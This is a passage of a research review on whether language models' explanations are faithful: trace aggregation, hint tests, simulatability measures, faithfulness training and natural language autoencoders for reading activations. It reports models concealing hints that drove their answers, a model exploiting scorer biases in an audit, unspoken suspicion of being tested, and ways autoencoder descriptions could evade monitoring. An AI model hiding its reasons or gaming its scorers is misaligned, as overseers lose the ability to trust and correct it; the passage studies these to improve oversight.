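With an ordinary adapter, this mostly teaches the model to imitate whatever it is given, including mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore learn the starting values of φ in advance. They run the first three steps on thousands of mathematics problems, each time adjusting the starting values to make the altered model more likely to reproduce a good solution written by a much stronger model. On the 2026 AIME, with eight wrong traces per problem, Qwen3-1.7B scored 5.0% with an ordinary starting adapter and 26.7% with the learned one.

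The full test had 1,645 questions from ten benchmarks in mathematics and science. The table gives the average over the benchmarks for two sizes of receiver.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No traces, long reasoning | 28.5% | 46.7% |
| **All eight traces wrong** | | |
| Vote | 0% | 0% |
| Best aggregator that reads the traces | 13.0% | 19.6% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| **At most three of the eight right** | | |
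| Vote | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Best aggregator that reads the traces | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 35.4% | 57.6% |

The receiver scored 40.8% when given only wrong traces, which is impressive because it can't have copied a correct answer. The same model scored about six points higher when it had no traces and reasoned for longer. The wrong traces sharply reduced the accuracy of the aggregators that read them, but TTT-Consolidate avoided most of that loss.

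The scores don't predict what would happen with eight ordinary samples, because the researchers selected traces that were wrong. They collected 40 attempts at each question, eight from each of five models, and used the correct answers to pick eight failures. About half of the wrong traces came from the weakest model. When a model fails eight times in a row in ordinary use, the question is probably hard for it, but a question here could be fairly easy. The sets are still a good test of whether a method can use bad traces.

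If all 40 attempts at a question were right, or all were wrong, stronger models that were given the correct answer also rewrote some of them. Only two of the all-wrong sets contain rewritten traces, so this hardly affects the 23.6% and 40.8%. It is more of a concern for the sets with a few right traces, because on a question that none of the five models could solve, the only right traces were those a stronger model had corrected using the answer.

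Do wrong traces really contain something useful, or does the learned adapter do all the work? Wu and colleagues ran several controls on all-wrong sets with the smaller receiver:

| What the adapter trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5% |
| Eight copies of the question | 5.4% |
| Traces from other questions | 4.0% |
| One trace for each of eight adapters, then a vote | 11.7% |
| All eight traces together | 22.0% |

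The traces clearly helped, but only when they were for the question at hand. Training on all eight together also worked much better than training on each alone and voting afterwards, which is good evidence that the method combines material from different traces. Increasing the number of wrong traces from two to sixteen raised accuracy on three benchmarks from 15.2% to 26.5%, while an aggregator that read the traces in its prompt stayed around 4% or 5%.

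We know less about what the receiver gets from the wrong traces. Three strong language models compared 100 of the receiver's solutions with those traces and classified 98 as better solutions built from them. But comparing the texts alone can't show whether a correct step came from the traces or whether the receiver would have produced it without them.

### Right reasoning with the wrong answer attached

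An aggregator given full traces can still score well on ordinary sets by picking the most common answer. To test for this, Wu and colleagues took sets in which four to seven of the eight traces were right and swapped the right and wrong final answers, leaving the reasoning unchanged. A trace might now correctly add 12 to 50 and then give 68. An aggregator that follows the reasoning should still find 62, while one that counts answers should choose 68.

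The aggregators that read the traces mostly followed the answers. After the exchange, an untrained one lost up to 52 points on a benchmark, and one trained by reinforcement learning lost up to 64. They had scored 80% to 90% on several benchmarks before the exchange, and often scored below 30% after it. TTT-Consolidate lost 5 to 17 points.

This is strong evidence that these aggregators relied on the stated answers, much as Cheng and colleagues' receivers did when they had to answer immediately. It doesn't prove that they were counting answers, since an aggregator could also adopt the conclusion of one convincing trace without checking it. The test also didn't include AggLM. Wu and colleagues trained their own aggregator in a similar way, but it seems to have done worse than the untrained one, scoring 3.8% on all-wrong sets with the smaller model, compared with 13.0%. AggLM's lead over voting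 when few traces agree suggests that it does something besides counting.

TTT-Consolidate's losses from the exchange may be small partly because final answers have little effect on its training, and not because it uses the reasoning especially well. The training gives every token of a trace a similar role, and the final answer is only a few of the roughly 760 tokens in a typical trace. This would still be an advantage when the reasoning is better than the answers, but the method might do less well when the answers are good and the reasoning is poor.

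### Explanations that contradict each other

A single summary of explanations that disagree can be misleading, and Shah and colleagues' merged explanations may have had this problem. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* addresses it by voting on claims. Its explanations describe patterns in data, such as which bank customers leave. The system generates many explanations by rephrasing the instructions and hiding a random fifth of the features from the explainer in each round. It splits each explanation into claims, such as "a high balance raises the risk for new customers", and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

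The paper justifies using many explanations with a theorem that any simplified explanation will do badly if the cases it gets wrong become common enough. The theorem also applies to the merged explanation, which is itself simplified. The paper replies that merging shrinks the region of errors. This is plausible if the explanations make different mistakes, but a mistake that most of them share will remain after merging, just as it would in an ordinary vote.

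The receiver in that system predicts the truth about customers and patients. If it had to predict the explainer's answers instead, voting on claims could make its predictions worse. Suppose we ask the explainer that relies on the intensive care cue for ten explanations. Nine cite blood pressure, and one cites the move to intensive care. Voting would keep the blood pressure claim and remove the only one that lets a receiver predict the explainer's next answer. For this purpose, it seems better to keep all ten explanations and check each against the explainer's answers for other patients.

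The evidence here doesn't settle whether such a set would help. Pal and colleagues found that two models agreed more often when one of them had written the trace, so a single trace carries something about its writer, but a trace that several models wrote together has no single writer to predict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* argues that different kinds of explanation offer complementary views of a model, but the explanations it considers differ in form (highlighted words, free-text reasons and reasoning traces). Ten free-text reasons that contradict each other pose a different problem, because the receiver has to work out which, if any, is faithful.

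## Do explanations report what drove the answer, and does the receiver need them to?

If an explainer gives conflicting explanations for an answer, asking it which is true only produces another explanation. Researchers therefore change the input and observe how the explainer responds. In an *intervention test*, they add or alter part of the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change when, and only when, it affected the answer. In a *prediction test*, a receiver reads the explanation and tries to predict the explainer's answers to other inputs.

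### Planted hints

Suppose we add "A senior doctor thinks the answer is no" to our patient's note, and the explainer switches from yes to no. The added line presumably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested models with hints of this kind. The models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that already seemed fixed, according to Hase and Potts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that reason at length and also found that traces frequently left out a hint that had changed the answer, according to Zaman and Srivastava in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). The Anthropic team considered traces valuable for spotting undesired behaviour,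 but not enough by themselves.

Newer results depend heavily on which text the receiver gets. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted how often open models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning traces and in the answers that followed.

| Model | Acknowledged in trace | Acknowledged in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
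| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

A receiver given only the final text from the first three models would almost never be told about the hint. The exact rates are less certain, because the study's two ways of scoring faithfulness gave overall figures of 69.7% and 82.6%. The scores differed most for hints that appeal to a user's opinion, where it is often unclear whether a passing mention counts as an acknowledgement.

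### Influence and mention

If a test covers only the hints that changed the answer, an explainer can get a perfect score by copying out its whole input, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar problem in practice. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour, then asked why it had agreed with a user's opinion. It credited the opinion almost as often when the opinion had not changed its answer (82% of cases) as when it had (84%).

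Siegel and colleagues therefore measure whether mention goes along with influence. For each change to an input, let I be 1 if the change altered the answer and 0 if it did not, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the change and 0 if it does not. Their measure, *Phi-CCT* (CCT is short for "correlational counterfactual test"), is the correlation between the two:

Phi-CCT = corr(I, M)

Suppose we add the line about intensive care to 100 notes, with these (invented) results:

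| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Did not change the answer | 10 | 40 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of the two "right" cells minus the product of the two "wrong" cells, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals: (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6. An explainer that mentions the line at random, however often, has an expected correlation of zero.

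Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into three sets of everyday questions, one of them e-SNLI. In one sentence pair, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and the second sentence says she is trying to let the class enjoy a field trip. When "enjoy" became "exultantly enjoy", Qwen2.5-72B switched from "neutral" to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the added word. In another pair, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building. When the building became "greyish", the model went from 99.8% sure that the text did not settle whether the man was outdoors to 93.8% sure that he was, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. No person would have guessed that the building's colour mattered, so testing an explanation requires changing the input, not just judging whether the explanation sounds right.

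A weakness of Phi-CCT is that its score depends on how often the changes alter the answer. If the line about intensive care altered the answer in only 20 of 1,000 notes, and the explainer still mentioned it 80% of the time when it mattered and 20% when it did not, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.21. Random words seldom matter (on one dataset, 1.4% of them changed Qwen's answer), so short explanations that mention little tend to score higher. Siegel and colleagues add a second measure that avoids this. They ask for explanations of five different lengths and calculate how well mentions separate influential words from the rest, regardless of how many words are influential.

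In another version of the test, the explainer proposes the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checks whether it does. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and on one dataset it ranged from 4% to 89% across the Llama models. But an edit that reverses the meaning of a text would change any competent model's answer, so a large model may succeed through skill at the task, without any special self-knowledge.

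### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread over billions of parameters, so any short text must leave most of it out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it.

They then replaced these traces with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the traces had affected the answers even though they didn't mention the hint. The researchers also sampled many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it close to 90% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the other two models. Sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention when the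 hint was hidden in metadata or in black squares beside an option.

The first result addresses a different question from the hint test. Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether a trace *influences* the answer from whether it *describes* what influenced the answer. A trace can do the first without the second. For example, a doctor's opinion may lead the explainer to look for signs that the patient is well, and those signs may then produce the "no", even if the trace never mentions the opinion. The second result is useful mainly to a receiver that reads many explanations, because at least one of them may mention the true cause, even if such mentions are rare.

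Zaman and Srivastava point out that an omission is not a false statement, but for some receivers the difference doesn't matter. If the task is to predict what the explainer would say without the doctor's opinion, an explanation that leaves out the opinion fails just as a false one would.

### Predicting the explainer's next answer

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction test. In *forward simulation*, the receiver predicts the answer that the explanation is about, so an explanation can help just by revealing that answer. LAS tries to correct for this problem. In *counterfactual simulation*, the receiver already has that answer and predicts the answer for a changed input.

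Mayne and colleagues ran the largest test of the second kind:

1. The explainer gets a case, such as a patient's record, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers take a second case from the same dataset that differs from the first in one or two features.
3. The receiver predicts the explainer's answer to the second case. It does this twice, once from the first case and its answer, and once with the explanation added.
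4. The explainer answers the second case, which shows whether the receiver was right.

The study used 18 explainers from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five receivers: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Three datasets are medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), three are about people's income, jobs and response to bank marketing, and one has moral dilemmas for a driverless car. Every question has two possible answers.

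If a receiver is already right 90% of the time, an explanation can add at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement, as Althoubi did for voting. Where A is the receivers' accuracy, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means they removed 30% of the receiver's errors. A negative value means the explanations made the receiver's predictions worse.

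Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. NSG varied widely between datasets, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, and on some datasets, explanations from some models made no difference or lowered accuracy.

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because explainers do not always give the same answer to the same case. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much by sampling two explainers repeatedly. A receiver that always predicted the explainer's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall from 100% comes from what the explanations leave out or get wrong, or from receivers failing to use the information in them.

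Larger models explain themselves more faithfully on some tests but not on others. Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness improved steadily with size across 75 models. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern within the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among the commercial models, and Hase and Potts found that larger models were not more faithful before special training. Perhaps very small models explain badly because they perform badly in general, and size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable.

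### Whose explanation helps most?

A plausible explanation might help the receiver no matter who wrote it, by pointing out which features usually matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same case. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Explainer's family | Own explanation | Outside explanation | Difference in points |
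|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than an outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to knowledge about themselves. Models that write reasoning traces may get some of this advantage from reading their own, but the Gemma models do not write traces and still had it.

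The outside explanations in the table provide about nine-tenths of the gain, although they contain no inside information about the explainer. Most of what helps the receiver therefore seems to be general knowledge, such as that a model asked about heart disease will probably give weight to chest pain. The NSG measures how useful explanations are for predicting a model, and only the last two to four points are evidence that the model has information about itself that others lack.

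Even those points may not come from a model inspecting its own workings. The outside model was explaining its own answer and had no other information about the explainer. If GPT-5 gives more weight to age than Gemini does, its explanations will probably mention age more often, even without such inspection. Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical records of how one of them behaves, then had both predict that model's behaviour in new cases. The model predicting itself did no better than the other, whichever of the two was being predicted. They note that an earlier experiment with the same two models and planted hints did find an advantage, so the question is still open.

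### Explanations that mislead every receiver

Mayne and colleagues also measured the share of explanations after which all five receivers were wrong. It was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 12.9% for the smallest Gemma model. For the larger and commercial models it was mostly between 6% and 9%, with 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one dilemma, a driverless car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A receiver that believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight ahead again. The men die in both versions, which suggests that the choice depended on the pedestrians' sex rather than on the principle. Claude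 Opus 4.5 did much the same here.

This apparent case of a model hiding a prejudice is not typical. Mayne and colleagues checked which changed features went with misleading explanations. In the income questions, changes to education and occupation raised the risk, while changes to sex, race and age made no difference. Most failures seem to reflect difficulty describing how the model weighs relevant facts against each other.

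### Explaining mistakes

The cases in that experiment are short lists of features, and a good explanation can list the ones that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour with less obvious causes. They had Claude Opus 4.6 search models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour and then investigate its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code had parameters called "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest possible result. When Claude renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

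Receivers had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Explanations from two untrained explainers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, did not help any of the five receivers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

A reasoning trace can also misreport what drove the answer. Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model always picked it, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the show was last, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

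*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both people and models as receivers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Karvonen and colleagues probably got a negative result because they looked for behaviour that a reader would not expect, and an explainer that gives the expected sort of reason will usually be wrong about such behaviour. Their strongest receivers could also predict a good deal from the conversation alone, which left less for an explanation to add. Still, people most often want explanations for strange behaviour, so the gains on patient records may be a poor guide to how explanations would perform in an investigation.

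### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests do not suit language models. They take three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had found behind tests that alter the input, and reject each of them:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a single language model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same input twice.
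- A model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a language model may ignore the input and rely on what it already knows. Some go on predicting a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

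The first objection is strong against tests that run the model once on each input. Newer tests account for it. Karvonen and colleagues compare many responses before and after each edit, and count an edit as effective only if it changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues measure how much inconsistency limits their scores.

It is hard to say how complete an explanation should be. If a comma changed the answer, the comma was a cause, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete. But a useful explanation can't list every such accident. Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by filtering out unstable behaviour, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. That makes the test fairer to explanations, but it leaves out the behaviour that is hardest to explain.

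The third objection mostly does not affect prediction tests. Mayne and colleagues use real cases and change up to two features together, so the inputs stay natural and the features can interact. The receiver only has to predict the answer, however the explainer reaches it. Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude prediction tests in a footnote, saying that these tests are rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. This is a significant gap because the best evidence for explanations comes from prediction tests.

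They argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to how it reached that answer. They could therefore reply that an explanation may improve predictions just by describing how models like this one usually decide. The success of the outside explanations fits this account well.

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests will soon have nothing to detect, because newer models are less easily swayed. That has not happened yet with open models. The hints Hase and Potts used in training still changed gpt-oss-120b's answer to 35% of questions on average.

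### Training explainers to be faithful

Nobody can write out the faithful explanation of a model's answer for it to imitate, because the true cause is unknown. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, approximate it with a single word. They blank out each word w of an input x in turn and measure how much less probable the model's answer ŷ becomes:

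influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

The model is trained to name the most influential word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would change the answer. An explanation counts as faithful if making the edit changes the answer.

This training raised the score in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style of explanation. The 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2's score for naming the decisive word in a post rose from 12% to 30%. Scores stayed low partly because many answers do not depend on one word. Even the words chosen for training changed the answer only about a third of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained to name words in posts, also improved by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics, two tasks it had not practised explaining. With the other two styles, the training did not reliably carry over to new tasks.

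In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) aim to make free-text explanations more faithful through reinforcement learning. They insert either a random word or an opinion ("My teacher believes the answer is A") into a question. The explainer gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or leaves out one that did not. Half of the insertions in the training data had changed the answer, so always mentioning insertions would earn no more than never mentioning them. The table gives Phi-CCT before and after training.

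| Explainer and insertion | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

The gains on familiar tasks are large, but only Qwen with opinions kept all of its gain on new tasks. With random words, almost nothing carried over. Training on one kind of insertion also did little for the other. The best case was Llama, which scored 0.18 on random words after training on opinions, compared with 0.05 before. (Cheah and colleagues describe this transfer in the opposite direction in their text, but their full results show only 0.06 there.)

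Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered. They did not update the record afterwards, although training can change the explainer's answers as well as its explanations. The gains may therefore be partly an artefact of answers changing to fit the record better. The explanations also became shorter, probably because saying less lowers the risk of mentioning something irrelevant.

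Hase and Potts use the prediction test to train the explainer. The explainer answers a question that contains a hint, and a receiver reads its trace and predicts what the explainer would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the explainer rewrites its trace to acknowledge the hint's influence, up to ten times, until the receiver predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful traces more probable and the failed ones less probable. The explainer may still follow a hint, such as a professor's opinion, as long as its trace reveals that it did.

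For gpt-oss-120b, this improved the receiver's score on hints by 35 points. The score combines how often the receiver detects an influential hint with how often it correctly dismisses a harmless one. When the researchers tried more general changes, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most, the receiver's accuracy rose by only 2 points. Training on hints in favour of an answer did not carry over to hints against one.

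The difference between 35 and 2 points suggests that much of this training teaches a habit, roughly "mention the professor if the professor mattered", rather than a general ability to report causes. Experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained explainers on thousands of investigated cases, also suggest this. Explainers that learned to answer yes or no about the effect of an edit improved on new kinds of prompts. But learning to write free explanations led to ones that helped weak receivers and made the strongest less accurate, because the explanations had become specific and confident but were often still wrong.

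### When the receiver needs a faithful explanation

Suppose there are 100 new patients, 40 in intensive care and 60 on the ordinary ward. Fifteen are in shock, 12 of them in intensive care, and blood pressure identifies exactly those 15. (These numbers are invented and tidier than real ones.) The explainer still predicts shock for everyone in intensive care and no one else. A receiver with no medical knowledge adopts whichever rule the explanation gives. The table shows how many of the receiver's 100 predictions are right.

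| Explanation | Is the patient in shock? | What will the explainer say? |
|---|---|---|
| "Her blood pressure is low" (true but unfaithful) | 100 | 69 |
| "She is in intensive care" (faithful) | 69 | 100 |

Faithfulness is irrelevant to the first question, and here it even does harm. A receiver that wants to know about the world needs explanations that are true and relevant, whether or not the explainer used them to reach its answer. The earlier experiments support this, since Dhaini and colleagues' trained classifiers gained most on e-SNLI from human-written explanations, which cannot report any model's reasons.

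Even this receiver can be misled, because an explainer that has already settled on yes can choose true facts that support it. For a patient who is not in shock, it might mention her fast pulse and confusion and leave out her normal blood pressure. The receiver can notice the omission only if it also has the note.

Whether a judge needs a faithful explanation depends on what it can check. If it can compare the stated reasons with the note and has enough medical knowledge to tell whether they justify the answer, it can treat them like a proof, which is valid however its author found it. A judge without that knowledge has to decide how far to trust the explainer. Being told that the answer came from the line about intensive care would help it a great deal, while an explanation about blood pressure would give it false confidence.

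Anyone overseeing the explainer is asking the second question in the table, often about situations nobody has tried yet. An average gain in prediction helps somewhat, but the failures may fall in the cases that matter most. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives no guarantee for the worst case. Siegel and colleagues add that good scores on everyday questions could overstate how faithful a model is elsewhere, because the real reason for an everyday answer is usually one that people find acceptable. A model that concealed only the reasons people would object to could therefore score well.

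An overseer can still use an unreliable explanation as a hypothesis. If an explanation attributes the answer to blood pressure, the overseer can change the blood pressure in the note, then remove the line about intensive care, and see which edit changes the answer. Some questions cannot be checked this way. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test, a question that no clean edit to the prompt would answer. The overseer then has to look for evidence inside the model, which explanations of its internal states are meant to provide.

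## Can a second model test an explanation by rebuilding what it describes?

An explanation can also describe a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. Each layer produces one list for every token, and in Qwen2.5-7B each list contains 3,584 numbers. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, so researchers have language models describe them in words. A second model can then test the description by trying to recover the numbers from it.

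### Predicting a neuron from its description

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to test explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. A neuron is a single unit that produces one number per token. One model was given texts on which the neuron was most active and described what they had in common. The second model was given this description and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The closer the predictions came to the real activity, the higher the description scored. This resembles the simulatability tests in the previous section, except that the second model predicts a number inside GPT-2 instead of a model's answer.

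Suppose a neuron responds to "86/50" and "118" in our patient note and to nothing else. The description "blood pressure and pulse readings" predicts this perfectly, but so does "numbers above 80". We would need other notes to tell which is right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Bills and colleagues acknowledged this problem. A description can score highly even if it names something that usually accompanies what the neuron responds to. Dingeto (2026) cites a later study in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that tested neuron descriptions causally and found many errors.

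### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train two models together. The *verbalizer* describes a whole activation at once, and the *reconstructor* rebuilds the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the target model, which produced the activation, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this warm start, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
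2. The verbalizer then gets a new activation h, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared distance between the two lists:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*,

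FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gave 0.6 to 0.8.

L does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep the text in ordinary English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start and a penalty for drifting from it.

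### What the descriptions found in audits

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt clearly suggested it. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers.

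They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI agents had to discover why the model behaved as it did. Agents with the autoencoder could do this without searching the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably managed. The autoencoder didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours, and it gave no benefit to those that could search only the data containing the documents.

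This is a practical success, but it is weaker evidence that the activations contained the information. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the invented study and may have supplied some of that knowledge itself.

The third use was to detect whether Claude suspected a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. They counted 4% of responses as suspicious in ordinary coding conversations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and Claude never voiced suspicion on seven of those 10. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way, so the results don't establish that Claude believed it was being tested.

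Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and confirming any finding by another method. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so covering every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

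### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains it. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score little or not at all.

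Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version. Suppose the verbalizer V wrote "shock" wherever it now writes "no shock", and the other way round, and the reconstructor R swapped the words back before rebuilding the activation. If σ stands for the swap, then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The two swaps cancel, so the reconstruction is as good as before, but anyone who takes the description literally now gets every diagnosis wrong. The same holds for any reversible change to the text, so even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that the words have their usual meaning.

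The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders behave like this, and the warm start makes a wholesale swap of meanings unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a paraphrase of "no shock" still means "no shock", so the test would miss a code that swaps meanings.

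Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one on Claude's normal guesses and one on deliberately false ones. In one false guess, for an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model then judged the claims in the finished descriptions.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
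|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first while making almost no true claims. Training for reconstruction also made the normal one less truthful, though it did remove useless text. When Claude ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. False claims may remain because, unlike that sentence, they vary with the input, or because the reconstructor doesn't use them. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67.

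These autoencoders were small, and their explanations were much less truthful than those from Anthropic's autoencoders. But Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is another reason not to use FVE as a measure of truth.

Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, reports in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that the rebuilt activation was closest to the correct one, out of a pool of 1,000, 95.7% of the time. Chalnev takes this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to description and back works, not that the descriptions are good. According to Denamganaï, *linear probes* classified the same activations better than Chalnev's descriptions did. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results, so it is useful only for the question it was trained on.

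### Changing a claim, then changing the reconstructor

Dingeto examined individual claims in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changes one claim, such as "her pulse is fast" to "her pulse is slow", and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If r(z) is the quality of the reconstruction from description z, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a claim c counts as *grounded* when

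r(z) − r(z with c changed) > τ

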